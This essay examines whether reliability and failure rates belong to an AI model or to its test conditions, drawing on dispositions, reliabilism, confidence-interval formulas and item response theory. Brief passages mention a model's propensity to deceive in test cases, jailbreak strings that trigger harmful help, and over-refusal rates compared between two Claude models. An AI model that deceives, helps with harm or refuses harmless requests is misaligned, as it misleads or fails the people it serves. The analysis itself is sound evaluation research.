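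Suárez's version most easily allows for a property that belongs to the model alone. Suárez describes propensities as displayed in chances and takes no position on whether their bearers are objects or entire experimental set-ups. A theorist could then say that the weights have an underlying property that helps explain why the model fails more often in some set-ups than in others. Each measured failure rate would display that property under particular conditions, and the property would belong to the model even though the rates did not.

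A propensity would explain a model's failures only if researchers could describe it independently of those failures. Eagle recalls the old joke that a drug puts people to sleep because it has a "dormitive virtue", and makes the same complaint about propensities that theorists introduce merely by naming them. If all that is known about a model's propensity to deceive is that the model deceived in 3% of test cases, calling this a propensity adds no information and gives no reason to expect 3% on a different set of cases.

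## Over which range of conditions a model counts as reliable

The best case for saying that reliability belongs to the model compares it to fragility. People call a glass fragile without saying how far it will fall or onto what. Perhaps a model can likewise be reliable or unreliable without any conditions being specified, and a test distribution is only a means of finding out which. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that an object can have a disposition even if the conditions that trigger it never occur. A glass can be fragile even if it never falls, and a model would likewise have a disposition to fail even if it never met the inputs that trigger failure.

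### How many falls make a glass fragile

On the simplest analysis, a glass is fragile if and only if it would break if dropped. But a glass packed in foam would survive the fall and is still fragile. Philosophers say the foam *masks* the disposition. A common way to repair the analysis is to specify the fall exactly, including its height, the hardness of the floor and even the density of the air.

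David Manley and Ryan Wasserman, in *On linking dispositions and conditionals* (2008), argue that no single conditional, however exact, is enough to define a disposition. Vetter's *On Linking Dispositions and Which Conditionals?* recounts their example of a sturdy concrete block with one weak spot. If the block lands on a particular corner at just the right angle and force, a chain reaction breaks it, but nobody would call the block fragile. A crystal glass that would survive one particular fall is still fragile. Fragility also comes in degrees, whereas a conditional is either true or false. Manley and Wasserman therefore propose that a thing is disposed to do M in conditions C if and only if it would do M in a suitable proportion of the specific cases of C.

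A model is like the concrete block if it refuses every harmful request except those that end in one particular string of characters. On this account, its failure on that string doesn't make it disposed to help with harm in general. But while people don't usually look for the weak corner of a block, attackers can search for the string and share it, so the developer may still have to fix the weakness.

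A proportion also needs weights. We can say that a glass breaks in every fall, or in at least one, without deciding how much each kind of fall counts, but we can't say what proportion of falls break it. Suppose it breaks in falls of more than 1 metre, and we consider falls from 0 to 4 metres. If equal ranges of height count equally, the glass breaks in 75% of cases. If equal ranges of impact speed count equally, the same glass breaks in 50%, because speed grows with the square root of height and a 1-metre fall ends at half the speed of a 4-metre fall. For a model, the query distribution D provides the weights, and R(D) is the proportion of failures.

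The proportion also depends on which cases are counted. Vetter estimates that a typical fragile object breaks in at least 70% of cases where someone drops it, but perhaps in under 1% of all situations, since it spends most of its time safely in a cupboard. Manley and Wasserman let context set the suitable proportion. Vetter asks what the proportion should be suitable for and finds no answer in their paper.

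Her other criticism concerns chance, and it applies to models that sample their outputs. An object might have a 99% chance of breaking in every fall. No fall would definitely break it, so an account that counts only definite breakages would not class it as fragile. Manley and Wasserman consider changing "would break" to "would probably break", but recognise that this is too crude for measuring degrees of fragility. If a configuration has a p(x) of 0.4 on every query, there is no query on which it would probably fail, yet it fails 40% of the time. Vetter's solution is to define the cases so finely that each one includes the outcome of the chance event. For a model, each case is then a single output rather than a query, and if the cases are weighted by their chances, the share that fail is again R(D).

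People can call a wine glass more fragile than a brick without stating how they weight different conditions, because they handle glasses in much the same way and almost any plausible weighting gives that ranking. Similarly, we can compare models' reliability without specifying a query distribution when the plausible distributions give the same ranking. They don't always do so. Claude Opus 4.6 had a higher over-refusal rate than Claude Sonnet 4.5 on one of Anthropic's two sets of harmless prompts and a lower rate on the other.

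### What a model can do when it tries

Philosophers have long analysed human abilities with conditionals, so that being able to swim means that you would swim if you tried. Harding and Sharadin, in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, adapt this idea to language models. On their account, a model can do X if and only if there is some set of background conditions under which it reliably succeeds across examples of X when it "tries". A model counts as trying to do X when the best explanation of its output is that the output is directed at doing X.

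Harding and Sharadin identify the model with its parameters and architecture alone. They treat the tokenizer (which splits text into tokens), the sampling procedure, the system prompt, the content filters and the wording of the task as background conditions. A configuration therefore combines the model, in their sense, with many of its background conditions. They regard the boundary between model and background conditions as largely conventional, and suggest that whatever evaluators hold fixed in all their evaluations can count as part of the model.

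"Trying" in this sense doesn't require a will or an intention. Suppose a user asks "What is 23 + 34?" and the model answers 57. If the model is trying to add, changing 23 to 24 should change the answer, but rephrasing the question as "What is the sum of 23 and 34?" should not. A model that answers 57 because the user told it to output 57 whatever the question will fail the first check. A model can be trying to add even if it gets the sum wrong, as long as its answers respond to the right features of the question. Harding and Sharadin accept that such checks can't always settle which explanation is best, and that researchers may have to examine the model's internal computation.

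The checks matter because a high score can come from something other than the ability being tested. Researchers who wanted to use a dataset of cause-and-effect pairs to test causal reasoning found that GPT-4 had largely memorised it. BERT, an earlier language model, scored well on tests of whether one sentence follows from others, largely by using cues such as shared words. It did worse on examples where those cues pointed to the wrong answer.

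The word "reliably" is there to exclude luck. A program that picks every token at random, with equal chances, could produce any correct answer, but it has hardly any abilities. Harding and Sharadin set no percentage for reliability, because the right threshold depends on the ability. For producing hate speech, one situation in which the model does it may be cause for concern. Their evaluation procedure discards the outputs on which the model did not try and looks at its success on the rest. If t(x) is the probability that it tries on query x, and s(x) is the probability that it succeeds when it tries, the success rate on the remaining outputs is

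Σ D(x) t(x) s(x) / Σ D(x) t(x)

The query distribution appears above and below the line, so restricting attention to attempts does not remove the dependence on D.

The conditional analysis separates what a model can do from what it tends to do. Suppose that a model refuses 90% of requests for malware, attempts the other 10%, and succeeds in 95% of its attempts. Most people would say that it can write malware, but it supplies working malware in response to only 9.5% of requests. A safety evaluator usually wants the 9.5% figure, because safety training is meant to change whether the model tries. If a jailbreak makes the model attempt every request, its ability stays the same and its failure rate rises about tenfold. The conditional analysis is therefore a good argument that a model's capabilities belong to it across many configurations, but not that its failure rate does.

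Harding and Sharadin also recognise abilities that are specific to a deployment. To assess one, evaluators hold fixed whatever the developer holds fixed. In a chat product, users can change only their prompts, and in a customer-service product with a menu of set questions, they may not be able to change even those. If a filter blocked every harmful output, the model would lack the ability to produce harm in that deployment but keep the general ability, just as a glass packed in foam stays fragile. Conversely, someone who has memorised every vase at one auction house can spot the forgeries there without being able to spot forgeries in general. To make a claim about a deployment, an evaluator must know which queries will occur in it.

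### The generality problem

Epistemologists face a similar problem with beliefs. *Process reliabilism*, which Alvin Goldman set out in 1979, is the view that a belief is justified when a reliable process produced it. But the process that produces a belief belongs to many types. Someone who believes that a daylight photograph contains a dog because an image classifier labels it that way is relying on an AI system, on this particular classifier, and on this classifier's labels for dogs in daylight. These types may produce true beliefs at different rates, and reliabilists have to say which type determines whether the belief is justified. This is the *generality problem*, which is related to the reference class problem.

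Buijsman (2023), in *Over What Range Should Reliabilists Measure Reliability?*, points out that even after choosing a process type, we still have to decide which instances of the process to count. Reliability is the number of true beliefs divided by the total number of beliefs, so it depends on that decision. Buijsman argues that the leading solutions to the generality problem don't let us avoid the decision by choosing a narrower type, such as "believing the classifier about clear photographs of dogs". Juan Comesaña, for example, classifies a process by the evidence for the belief, and a user who sees only the output always has the same evidence, namely that the AI gave that answer. Jack Lyons classifies a process by its steps and by the factors that change how a person thinks. A difficult photograph makes the classifier less accurate, but it does not change how the user thinks.

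James Beebe's account leads to narrower types because it divides a process by every factor that affects the chance of a true belief. Critics reply that the division will continue until each type contains only true beliefs or only false ones. Lyons imagines someone who adds two numbers whenever they should multiply them. Among positive whole numbers, this gives the right answer only for 2 × 2, so a type containing only that problem would count this bad method as perfectly reliable.

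If a language model samples its outputs, the division into types could stop sooner, at "this configuration answering this exact query". That type fails with probability p(x), which may not hold for any other query.

### Four candidates for the range

Buijsman objects to measuring reliability over all possible inputs because virtually every machine learning algorithm is unreliable over that range, including algorithms that work well in use. The range looks the most neutral because nobody has selected the inputs, but most possible inputs to an image classifier are meaningless static. Restricting the range to realistic photographs does not solve the problem. In an experiment by Alcorn and colleagues, a classifier recognised vehicles in their usual positions but misclassified them in 97% of possible poses, and mistook an overturned school bus for a snowplough.

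Counting every input in the range equally is a choice of weights, so the range is less neutral than it looks. If a language model has 100,000 tokens in its vocabulary, there are 100,000 times as many possible queries of 21 tokens as of 20. Queries of the maximum length would therefore get about 99.999% of the weight, and nearly all of them would be gibberish. A security team may still want to search the whole range for the highest value of p(x), which doesn't depend on any weights. But a single jailbreak that works almost every time brings that value close to 1, so a model with one weakness can have the same maximum as a model with thousands.

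*Training conditions* are the traditional choice in machine learning. As Grote, Genin and Sullivan explain in *Reliability in Machine Learning*, statistical learning theory equates a model's reliability with its accuracy on new samples from the distribution that supplied its training data. The attraction is a mathematical guarantee. If the evaluators draw n test cases independently at random from D, and the developers have not used those cases to choose the model, Hoeffding's inequality gives

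P(|observed failure rate − R(D)| ≥ ε) ≤ 2e^(−2nε²)

With 1,000 test cases, the probability that the measured failure rate is off by five percentage points or more is at most about 1.3%. This bound applies only to the distribution from which the test cases were drawn.

Some philosophers would favour the training range for a different reason. Peter Graham holds that a process should be reliable in the normal circumstances in which it acquired its function, and a trained model acquires its function from its training data. Buijsman replies that the data may leave out normal circumstances. For example, a vision system misread a stop sign with a few pieces of tape on it as a speed-limit sign, and it would be strange to call such a sign abnormal. It is also unclear what the training range of a large language model is, because developers train it first on a vast amount of text, often nearly the whole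 internet, and then on smaller collections. Grote and colleagues ask whether data inside and outside such a distribution can still be meaningfully distinguished. Even if they can, how often a subject comes up on the internet may have little to do with how often users ask about it.

Defining the range by *intended use* keeps it from depending on which data happened to be collected, but Buijsman considers designers' intentions a fickle basis for measuring reliability. Designers may hope that a system will do far more than it can. They may also expect too little, as probably happened with GPT-3, which handled many more language tasks than its developers had anticipated. Users could be justified in relying on it for those tasks even though nobody had planned for them. A statement of intended use also seldom specifies how often each condition will occur. "Customer support", for example, doesn't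 specify how many customers will be angry or will write in Welsh. And if intention alone determined the range, a developer could lower the failure rate by rewriting the intended use after seeing the failures.

*Actual use* has the strongest practical claim because it covers the failures that users will meet. (Software engineers call a description of how often each kind of use occurs an operational profile.) Buijsman's main objection is that an average over actual use can misrepresent individual cases. In one study, commercial systems that classified gender from photographs were right about 99% of the time for white men but only 65.3% of the time for the group they classified least accurately. Suppose a system with these two accuracies is used only on photographs of these two groups. If 90% of the photographs show white men, its failure rate is about 4.4%, and if half do, the rate is about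 17.9%. Neither figure is close to the failure rate for either group, which is about 1% for white men and 34.7% for the other group.

Actual use also changes. Before the Covid-19 pandemic, a sudden purchase of garden equipment was a useful sign of fraud, but during it many honest customers started buying such equipment. Grote and colleagues add that a model can change the conditions in which people use it, as financial models can influence the markets they describe. In that case, evaluators have no fixed distribution of use to find before release.

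An evaluator could ask whether performance stays stable as the range of conditions changes, instead of choosing one range. Grote and colleagues describe a similar definition of robustness, in which a model is robust if its performance is relatively stable under reasonable changes to, for example, the deployment distribution. The context determines which changes are reasonable and how much accuracy the model may lose. Testing this is useful, but the evaluator still has to decide which changes to include.

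### A range that moves with the input

Buijsman prefers a local range, which differs from one output to the next. To judge whether a user is justified in believing an output, we should look at similar inputs and at outputs with similar content. If the classifier reports a hammer, the relevant cases include those in which it reports a hammer and those in which it misses one. The condition about content is needed because vision models can be good at recognising hammers and teapots but bad at recognising printers.

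Formally, this replaces the single distribution D with a distribution Dₓ for each input x, concentrated on cases close to x. The reliability of the output is then 1 − R(Dₓ), where R(Dₓ) is the failure rate on Dₓ. It may be about 99% for a photograph of a white man and far lower for a photograph of someone else, and both figures can be correct because Dₓ differs between the two photographs.

Buijsman also requires that reliability over the local range not be accidental. In an example from the philosophical literature, Fortuna has seen one barn in her life, which was yellow, and now takes every yellow building to be a barn. In her region, all the yellow buildings happen to be barns and many other buildings are façades, so she is right every time, but only by luck. A machine learning model can also be right by luck. Grote and colleagues mention a classifier that distinguished wolves from huskies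 by the snow in the background, which works only as long as the wolves are photographed in snow. Buijsman suggests that calibration or training on similar cases makes reliability non-accidental, but leaves a full account for later work.

For a user deciding whether to believe one answer, the local range works better than any of the four candidates, but it leaves open how large the range should be and how to measure similarity. Buijsman wants ranges that are fairly large but not too large. If the range is too small, adding the numbers instead of multiplying them will count as reliable for 2 × 2, and if it is too large, an average will again hide the differences between groups of faces. Similarity is even harder to measure for text. "How do I stop a virus spreading?" and "How do I start a virus spreading?" differ by one word, but a model may be much more likely to fail on one than on the other.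 A local range also gives a separate figure for each input, so it can't supply the single failure rate that a system card reports.

### From the original context to a new one

Medicine has long specified the conditions under which its products work. A molecule becomes a treatment only at a suitable dose, on a suitable schedule and for suitable patients, and clinical trials are partly meant to find the limits within which it helps. *What Can Artificial Intelligence Learn from Medicine?* (Ratti and Zuchowski, 2026) proposes that developers of machine learning systems should assemble the same kind of information, covering the circumstances in which they built the system, how they measured its performance, and what they intend it for.

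They then distinguish two kinds of reliability. *Ensemble-reliability* is a system's disposition to give adequate outputs consistently in its original context, and *use-reliability* is its disposition to do so in a new one. If developers train a model to read medical scans using images from several hospitals and types of scanner, they have more reason to believe that it has learnt stable patterns rather than the quirks of one machine, which supports its ensemble-reliability. To judge its use-reliability at another hospital, staff there have to compare their patients, equipment and expertise with those in the developers' records. A doctor makes a similar judgement when deciding whether a patient is sufficiently like the people in a drug trial.

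Ratti and Zuchowski define both kinds of reliability as dispositions of the system, but a system's use-reliability can be high at one hospital and low at another. Records of how two hospitals differ can give the staff good reason to trust or distrust a system, but they don't show how often it will fail. A system that fails on 2% of scans where it was built might fail on 2% or 20% at the next hospital. To find out which, the staff there need either results from their own scans or a way to calculate the new rate from the old results.

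## Accuracy on a fixed test set and accuracy over a population of questions

Even within one hospital, a score of 98% can describe either the scans in the test or all the scans of that kind the hospital might ever take. Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) distinguish these two quantities in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, publication AI 800-3 of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). They define *benchmark accuracy* as performance on exactly the questions in a benchmark, and *generalized accuracy* as performance on all potential questions similar to them.

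If a failure is a wrong answer, accuracy is 1 − R(D). For benchmark accuracy, D gives each of the n test questions a weight of 1/n. For generalized accuracy, D is the distribution of questions in the wider population. Both average the same failure profile, so generalized accuracy depends on a distribution as much as benchmark accuracy does.

Miller (2024) had already argued for the population view in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*. Miller assumes that evaluators drew their questions at random from a hypothetical, infinite, unseen "super-population", and aims to estimate the mean score over it. The average test score estimates both this mean and the accuracy on the fixed test set, but the likely size of the error is different for each.

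### Two sources of chance

Suppose that evaluators put each of n questions to a configuration K times, and that the outputs are independent. A single output to question x is a failure with probability p(x), so its variance is p(x)(1 − p(x)). Averaging K outputs divides that variance by K, and averaging over the n questions divides it by n again. If the questions are fixed, the variance of the measured rate is therefore

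E[p(1 − p)] / (nK)

where E means the average over the questions. If the evaluators also drew the questions at random, another draw would have included easier or harder ones. The average of n independently drawn values of p has variance Var(p)/n, and by the law of total variance the two parts add up:

Var(p)/n + E[p(1 − p)] / (nK)

Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, calls the first part data noise and the second prediction noise. Rerunning the same questions reduces only the prediction noise. Data noise doesn't cause variation between these runs, so evaluators have to infer it from how much results differ between questions.

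Suppose the configuration passes half the questions on a 200-question test 90% of the time and the other half 50% of the time, so its accuracy is 70%. The average of p(1 − p) is (0.09 + 0.25)/2 = 0.17, and Var(p) is 0.2² = 0.04, because every failure probability lies 0.2 from the mean of 0.3. The standard errors, given here in percentage points, are the square roots of the two variances of measured accuracy.

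| Outputs per question | Standard error for these 200 questions | Standard error for the population |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.9 | 3.2 |
| 10 | 0.9 | 1.7 |
| Unlimited | 0 | 1.4 |

A 95% interval extends about 1.96 standard errors on either side of the score. With ten outputs per question and a measured accuracy of 70%, the interval runs from 68.2% to 71.8% for the fixed test set and from 66.7% to 73.3% for the population of questions.

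Evaluators who pool all 2,000 outputs, as if each answered a separate question, get a standard error of 1.0 point, which is a little too large for the fixed set and much too small for the population. Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, measured a larger discrepancy when they ran 16 models on 99 programming problems, with two prompts and five runs each. The pooled interval was about twice the correct width for those problems and about half the correct width for new ones. With five runs, the two formulas give both factors if differences between problems account for three quarters of the variance of a single result.

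If questions cost nothing to write, evaluators interested in the population should ask more of them rather than repeat the same ones. In the example, 2,000 questions asked once give a standard error of 1.0 point, against 1.7 for 200 questions asked ten times. But questions do cost something. If adding one costs c_p and producing one output costs c_g, Zhou and colleagues put the most precise number of repeats for a given budget at

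K = √( E[p(1 − p)] c_p / (Var(p) c_g) )

If a question costs as much as 100 outputs, the best K in the example is about 21. They add that precision changes little near this value, and that two or three runs are enough to estimate the two parts of the variance.

Miller advises against setting the temperature to 0 to remove prediction noise. Suppose the probabilities of passing, p, are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so that Var(p) is 1/12. If temperature 0 turns every probability above one half into 1 and every other into 0, Var(p) triples to 1/4. The total variance is then no lower than with one sampled output per question at the original temperature, and sampling more outputs can't reduce it. Changing the temperature also changes the configuration being tested, and in another of Miller's examples it raises the expected score from 2/3 to 3/4.

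*Variance-adaptive confidence regions for fixed-benchmark binomial mixtures, with application to LLM evaluation* (Ye, 2026) describes the extreme case, in which a model always passes half the problems and never passes the rest. Every run gives exactly 50%, so the benchmark accuracy has no sampling error. If the benchmark were 200 problems drawn at random from a population, the estimate of accuracy over that population would still have a standard error of 3.5 percentage points.

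The two formulas are extreme cases of a more general one. If the population has only N questions and the evaluators draw n of them without replacement, survey statisticians multiply the term Var(p)/n by (1 − n/N). This factor is nearly 1 when the population is much larger than the test, and 0 when the test includes every question, which leaves only prediction noise. *LLM4SCREENLIT* (2025), which covers language models that sort research abstracts for systematic reviews, calls sampling error "meaningless" when evaluators know the right classification of every abstract in the review, but asks for an interval when they have checked a random subset and must decide whether to trust the model with the rest. "Meaningless" is a little strong for a model that samples its outputs, since a second run could classify some abstracts differently.

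Published intervals carry the same label whether they describe accuracy on a fixed test set or accuracy over a population of questions. *BC-Bench* (2026), a test of coding agents for business software, calculates its 95% interval by resampling the scores of five complete runs, so the interval covers run-to-run variation on a fixed set of tasks. *CodeLift* (2026), which presents a training method for coding models, resamples the problems and keeps the model's attempts at each one fixed. This comes close to the population error, because noise in the attempts also adds to the spread of scores across problems. A reader would therefore learn little about which experiment was more precise by comparing the widths of the two intervals.

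### What NIST found for 22 models

Keller and colleagues tested 22 language models on GPQA-Diamond (science questions), BIG-Bench Hard (a collection of reasoning tasks) and Global-MMLU Lite (questions in several languages). They compared direct calculations like those above with a *generalized linear mixed model*, or GLMM. A GLMM calculates the chance of a correct answer from two latent quantities, the language model's ability and the question's difficulty. It treats the difficulties as random draws from a distribution whose general shape the analyst assumes. To estimate generalized accuracy, the analyst averages the chance of a correct answer over that distribution, including difficulties that no test question had.

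NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the work, compares interval widths on GPQA-Diamond. For benchmark accuracy, the simple method, which divides the standard deviation of the results by √n, gives much wider intervals than a direct calculation that separates out prediction noise. For generalized accuracy, the simple method is valid but still gives the widest intervals. Running more trials per question narrows them, and the GLMM narrows them further. The accuracy estimates hardly change between methods.

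The GLMM's extra precision comes from its assumptions. If the question difficulties don't follow the assumed distribution, the interval may be narrow but centered on the wrong value. NIST claims the advantage for well-specified models, and notes that evaluators have some ways to check whether a GLMM's assumptions fit the data.

GLMMs also separate the variance between questions from the variance within them. A group of models averaged roughly 83% on two BIG-Bench Hard tasks: "Penguins in a Table", which asks about small tables of data, and "Formal Fallacies", which asks whether arguments are valid. The models were more consistent on each Penguins question than on each Formal Fallacies question, but their success varied more from one Penguins question to the next. By the formulas above, if both tests have the same number of questions and several outputs per question, the Penguins score measures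 accuracy on the test's own questions more precisely than the Formal Fallacies score does, but measures accuracy on similar questions less precisely.

NIST also reports that two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. For example, a second configuration that passes the first 100 questions 50% of the time and the other 100 questions 98% of the time scores 74%, against 70% for the configuration in the earlier example. With ten outputs per question, the standard error of the difference is 1.2 points for these 200 questions, so the second configuration is clearly better on them. The standard error for the population is 3.3 points, so a difference of 4 points could easily be due to the choice of questions. If 110 of the 200 questions had been of the first kind, the first configuration would have scored higher, and a random draw of 200 from an evenly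 divided population includes at least 110 of that kind about 9% of the time.

These two configurations disagree sharply about which questions are hard. Real models tend to agree, so much of the data noise cancels out when evaluators compare two models question by question. Wang made such comparisons across many benchmarks and found that prediction noise in the difference between two models usually exceeds data noise. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming questions, evaluators who ignored the pairing would need a difference of 11 points to distinguish two models with accuracies near 50% at the 5% significance level. With pairing and averaging over repeated outputs, they would need only 2 to 4 points. Even careful intervals can leave a ranking unsettled. In Zhou and colleagues' test, 12 of the 15 neighbouring pairs on the leaderboard were statistically indistinguishable.

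### Related questions and small test sets

The population formula assumes that evaluators drew every question independently. Many benchmarks instead ask several questions about one passage, or translate one question into several languages. A model that misreads the passage may then fail on all of its questions together. If each source supplies m questions, and ρ is the correlation between results from the same source, the variance of the average grows by a factor of about

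1 + (m − 1)ρ

Miller calculated standard errors with and without an adjustment for clusters of related questions, using results from Anthropic's models. On DROP, which has 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the adjustment raised the standard error from 0.44 to 1.34 points. On MGSM, which has 250 mathematics problems, each in ten languages, it raised the standard error from 0.86 to 1.62 points. MGSM's 2,500 questions are therefore about as informative as 700 independent ones. Clustering does not raise the standard error of accuracy on the fixed test set, because the model's outputs are independent of one another once the questions are fixed.

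*How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) shows that a confidence interval can be much too narrow if it ignores which problems share a template. GSM-Symbolic is built from templates for school mathematics problems, with many variants of each. Qiu repeatedly drew sets of 100 problems and scored one small mathematics model on each set. The standard deviation of the score was 2.7 points when the problems came from 100 templates and 9.2 points when they came from 10 templates with 10 variants each. Intervals that ignored the templates were 13 to 14 points wide in both cases. With 10 templates, these 95% intervals contained the score for the whole pool only 51% of the time.

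Resampling whole templates raised that to 85%. This method works even less well with fewer sources. For 40 coding tasks from a single repository in the benchmark SWE-bench Verified, Qiu's intervals from resampling repositories never contained the right score, since there was only one repository to resample. Evaluators with only one source have to use other data to estimate how much sources differ. When Qiu estimated ρ from separate questions or from other systems' results, the widened intervals covered the right score 93 to 98% of the time. This worked for the success rate of single attempts but not for the chance of at least one success in 16 attempts.

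Confidence intervals from small test sets can be unreliable even when the questions are independent. Most published intervals rely on the central limit theorem, by which the average of many independent results follows a bell curve. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated tests with a known true accuracy. With 100 questions, nominal 95% intervals based on the theorem contained the true accuracy 92.5% of the time, and with fewer questions they contained it less often.

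That figure averages over true accuracies spread evenly from 0 to 100%. The usual formula is less reliable when failures are rare. A configuration that fails 1% of the time has a 37% chance of answering 100 questions without a failure. When that happens, the formula gives a standard error of zero and an interval from 0 to 0, which excludes the true rate. The nominal 95% interval therefore contains the true rate only about 63% of the time.

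Bowyer and colleagues recommend either the Wilson interval, a formula designed for proportions, or a Bayesian interval that starts by treating every possible rate as equally likely. After no failures in 20 questions, both put the upper limit at about 16%. Both are easy to calculate and have no drawback in large tests. But both assume independent questions, and in the simulations with clustered questions, only a Bayesian method that modelled the clusters produced intervals that contained the true rate as often as they should at every test size.

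### What the population is

The population intervals above all assume that the questions are a random sample. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, reviewed 445 benchmarks and found that 17.1% used random sampling for at least some of their questions and 7.0% used only random sampling. Only 16.0% reported uncertainty estimates or statistical tests when comparing results. Some benchmarks have a definite population. GSM-Symbolic's templates can produce more problems, and a reviewer can draw abstracts at random from a complete list. For questions that experts wrote by hand, the population is hypothetical, like the endless trials in hypothetical frequentism, and nobody can say exactly which questions it includes.

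A benchmark can also be better balanced than a random sample. Bean and colleagues found that 55.2% of benchmarks at least partly used targeted sampling, which means defining a space of tasks and deliberately choosing items from across it. Suppose the 200-question test was designed to have 100 questions of each kind. Another test written to the same design would have the same split, so the split adds no chance variation. With ten outputs per question, the population standard error is then 0.9 points, rather than the 1.7 that would apply if the even split had arisen by chance.

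One response is to measure accuracy on the fixed test set and make no claim about a population. Ye considers this right for reporting results on a published benchmark, comparing two models on the same problems, or auditing a fixed bank of questions. Wang thinks it is appropriate only when the particular questions matter, as with a driving theory test whose questions are public or a famous open problem in mathematics. Wang is right that most readers want to know about a population, since few of them care about 200 particular questions. But their interest doesn't make the questions a random sample of that population, and without assuming a random sample, evaluators can estimate only accuracy on the benchmark.

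Publishing the questions can also break the assumption. *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (2026) distinguishes a model's score under the benchmark's own distribution from its score under an ideal distribution that excludes, as far as possible, material the model was trained on. If a model has memorised the answers to published questions, it will fail less often on them than on new questions of the same kind. Its benchmark accuracy is still correct, but evaluators can no longer treat those questions as typical of similar ones.

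An interval also can't correct for questions of the wrong kind. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, a mathematics competition that forbids calculators and so uses numbers that make the arithmetic easy. Results on it would not predict how well a model performs with larger numbers. Adding a thousand AIME problems would narrow the interval but still wouldn't test harder arithmetic. In Qiu's coding experiment, sampling repositories with equal probability, regardless of size, produced an average score 3 to 4 points below that on the full benchmark. Weighting the results by difficulty removed most of that bias, but Qiu could do this only because the full benchmark was available for comparison.

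Suppose that in actual use 80% of queries resemble the kind that the example configuration passes 90% of the time, and 20% resemble the other kind. Its accuracy in use is then 82%. The population interval from the 200-question test, 66.7% to 73.3%, does not include that figure. A test of 20 questions with one output each, drawn from the same evenly divided population and also scoring 70%, would give an interval from about 50% to 90%, which includes 82% only because it is so wide. With 20,000 questions and ten outputs each, the interval would narrow to 69.7% to 70.3%. The 12-point gap between 70% and 82% comes from the difference in the mix of questions, and evaluators would need to know the mix in actual use to correct for it.

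## Separating the model's ability from the difficulty of the questions

If evaluators could measure a model's ability separately from the difficulty of the questions, they could calculate its score on any mix of questions whose difficulty they knew. *Item response theory*, which psychologists developed for exams that people take, is the main attempt to do this. It replaces the failure profile with one number for each model and one or two numbers for each question.

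### Ability and difficulty on one scale

In the two-parameter version of the theory, the probability that a model answers a question correctly is

P(success) = σ(a(θ − b))

The model's ability is θ (theta) and the question's difficulty is b, on the same scale. The question's *discrimination*, a, is a positive number that controls how sharply the chance of success rises as ability increases relative to difficulty. The logistic function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), turns any number into a probability. It equals 0.5 when z is 0, so a model has a 50% chance of correctly answering a question whose difficulty matches its ability.

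Take a model with θ = 1 and questions with a = 1. It passes σ(1), or 73%, of questions with b = 0, and σ(−1), or 27%, of questions with b = 2. On a test with equal numbers of both it scores 50%. The three scores are very different, but θ is 1 throughout. If failure means a wrong answer, the failure rate is

R(D) = Σ D(x) [1 − σ(aₓ(θ − bₓ))]

R still depends on D, but according to the theory it does so only through the questions' a and b, so θ can belong to the model.

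Analysts usually estimate θ and b together from a table of which models passed which questions. The table determines only the differences between abilities and difficulties. Adding 5 to every θ and every b leaves every predicted probability unchanged, so an ability of 1 has no meaning until the analyst chooses a zero point for the scale.

### When the questions cancel out

The Danish mathematician Georg Rasch, who published his model in 1960, claimed that a comparison between two test-takers can be independent of the questions they answered. His model gives every question the same discrimination, which we can set to 1. The odds of success, P/(1 − P), are then e^(θ − b). Dividing one model's odds by another's gives

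e^(θ₁ − b) / e^(θ₂ − b) = e^(θ₁ − θ₂)

and the difficulty has cancelled out.

A model with θ = 1 passes 73% of questions with b = 0 and 27% of questions with b = 2. A model with θ = 0 passes 50% and 12%. The gap shrinks from 23 percentage points to 15, but the first model's odds of passing are about 2.7 times the second's in both cases. As a result, the first model passes 73% of the questions that exactly one of them passes, whatever the difficulty. An evaluator can therefore estimate the difference in ability from those questions without knowing how hard they are.

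The choice of questions still affects the precision of the estimate. These two models will get different results on about half of the questions with b = 0, but on fewer than 1% of those with b = −5, because both models pass nearly all of them. A test of such easy questions would need to be very large to tell the models apart.

Rasch's result follows algebraically from his model's assumptions, so it applies to AI models only if those assumptions hold. A single ability must account for success on all the questions, and each question must have the same difficulty for every model. Once the abilities and difficulties are known, the result on one question must give no further information about the result on another, which is unlikely if both questions concern the same passage. The questions must also have equal discrimination. If a question's discrimination, a, is 2 instead of 1, the odds of the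 two models differ by a factor of 7.4, so the comparison again depends on which questions are used.

Unequal discrimination is the least damaging of these failures. As long as the other conditions hold, the model with the higher θ is still more likely to answer each question correctly. Evaluators would lose Rasch's exact comparison, but reweighting the questions could not reverse the ranking.

### Difficulty from a written rubric

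Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) object in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* that ability estimates of this kind depend on which other models are in the table, and that the set of available models keeps changing. If Rasch's conditions held, adding new models would change the estimated differences only by sampling error, so larger shifts would mean that some condition had failed. Their evidence comes from two studies, published some months apart, that used a related method, factor analysis, and found different underlying factors in language models.

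They instead judge difficulty from the question itself. They wrote 18 rubrics, each for one kind of demand a question can make, such as logical reasoning or knowledge of the natural sciences. The levels run from 0, for no demand, to 5 and above. In one well-known puzzle, Sally looks for a marble without knowing that Anne has moved it. The puzzle might be at level 4 for understanding other minds and level 0 for quantitative reasoning.

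Two of the rubrics cover features that make a question harder without requiring more skill. Atypicality is how unlikely the question is to have appeared in textbooks or on the internet, where a model could have memorised it. Volume reflects how long the task takes. A model that gets 95% of simple additions right will complete a set of ten without a mistake only about 60% of the time, although each addition is no harder.

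GPT-4o applied the rubrics to 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks. On a sample, the levels it assigned had an average correlation of 0.86 with levels that five people had agreed on. To measure an ability, the researchers take one demand and keep only the questions on which no other demand has a higher level. They calculate the share of questions that the tested model answers correctly at each level and fit a logistic curve. The ability is the level at which the curve crosses 50%.

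For Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct, this gives an ability of 4.3 in natural science, and the model passes 62% of the questions used. Zhou and colleagues then imagine a test with 500 copies of each of the 699 level-5 questions, which would lower the model's accuracy to below 40%. Its ability would still be 4.3, because it would pass the same share of level-5 questions and the fitting method gives equal weight to every level with enough questions.

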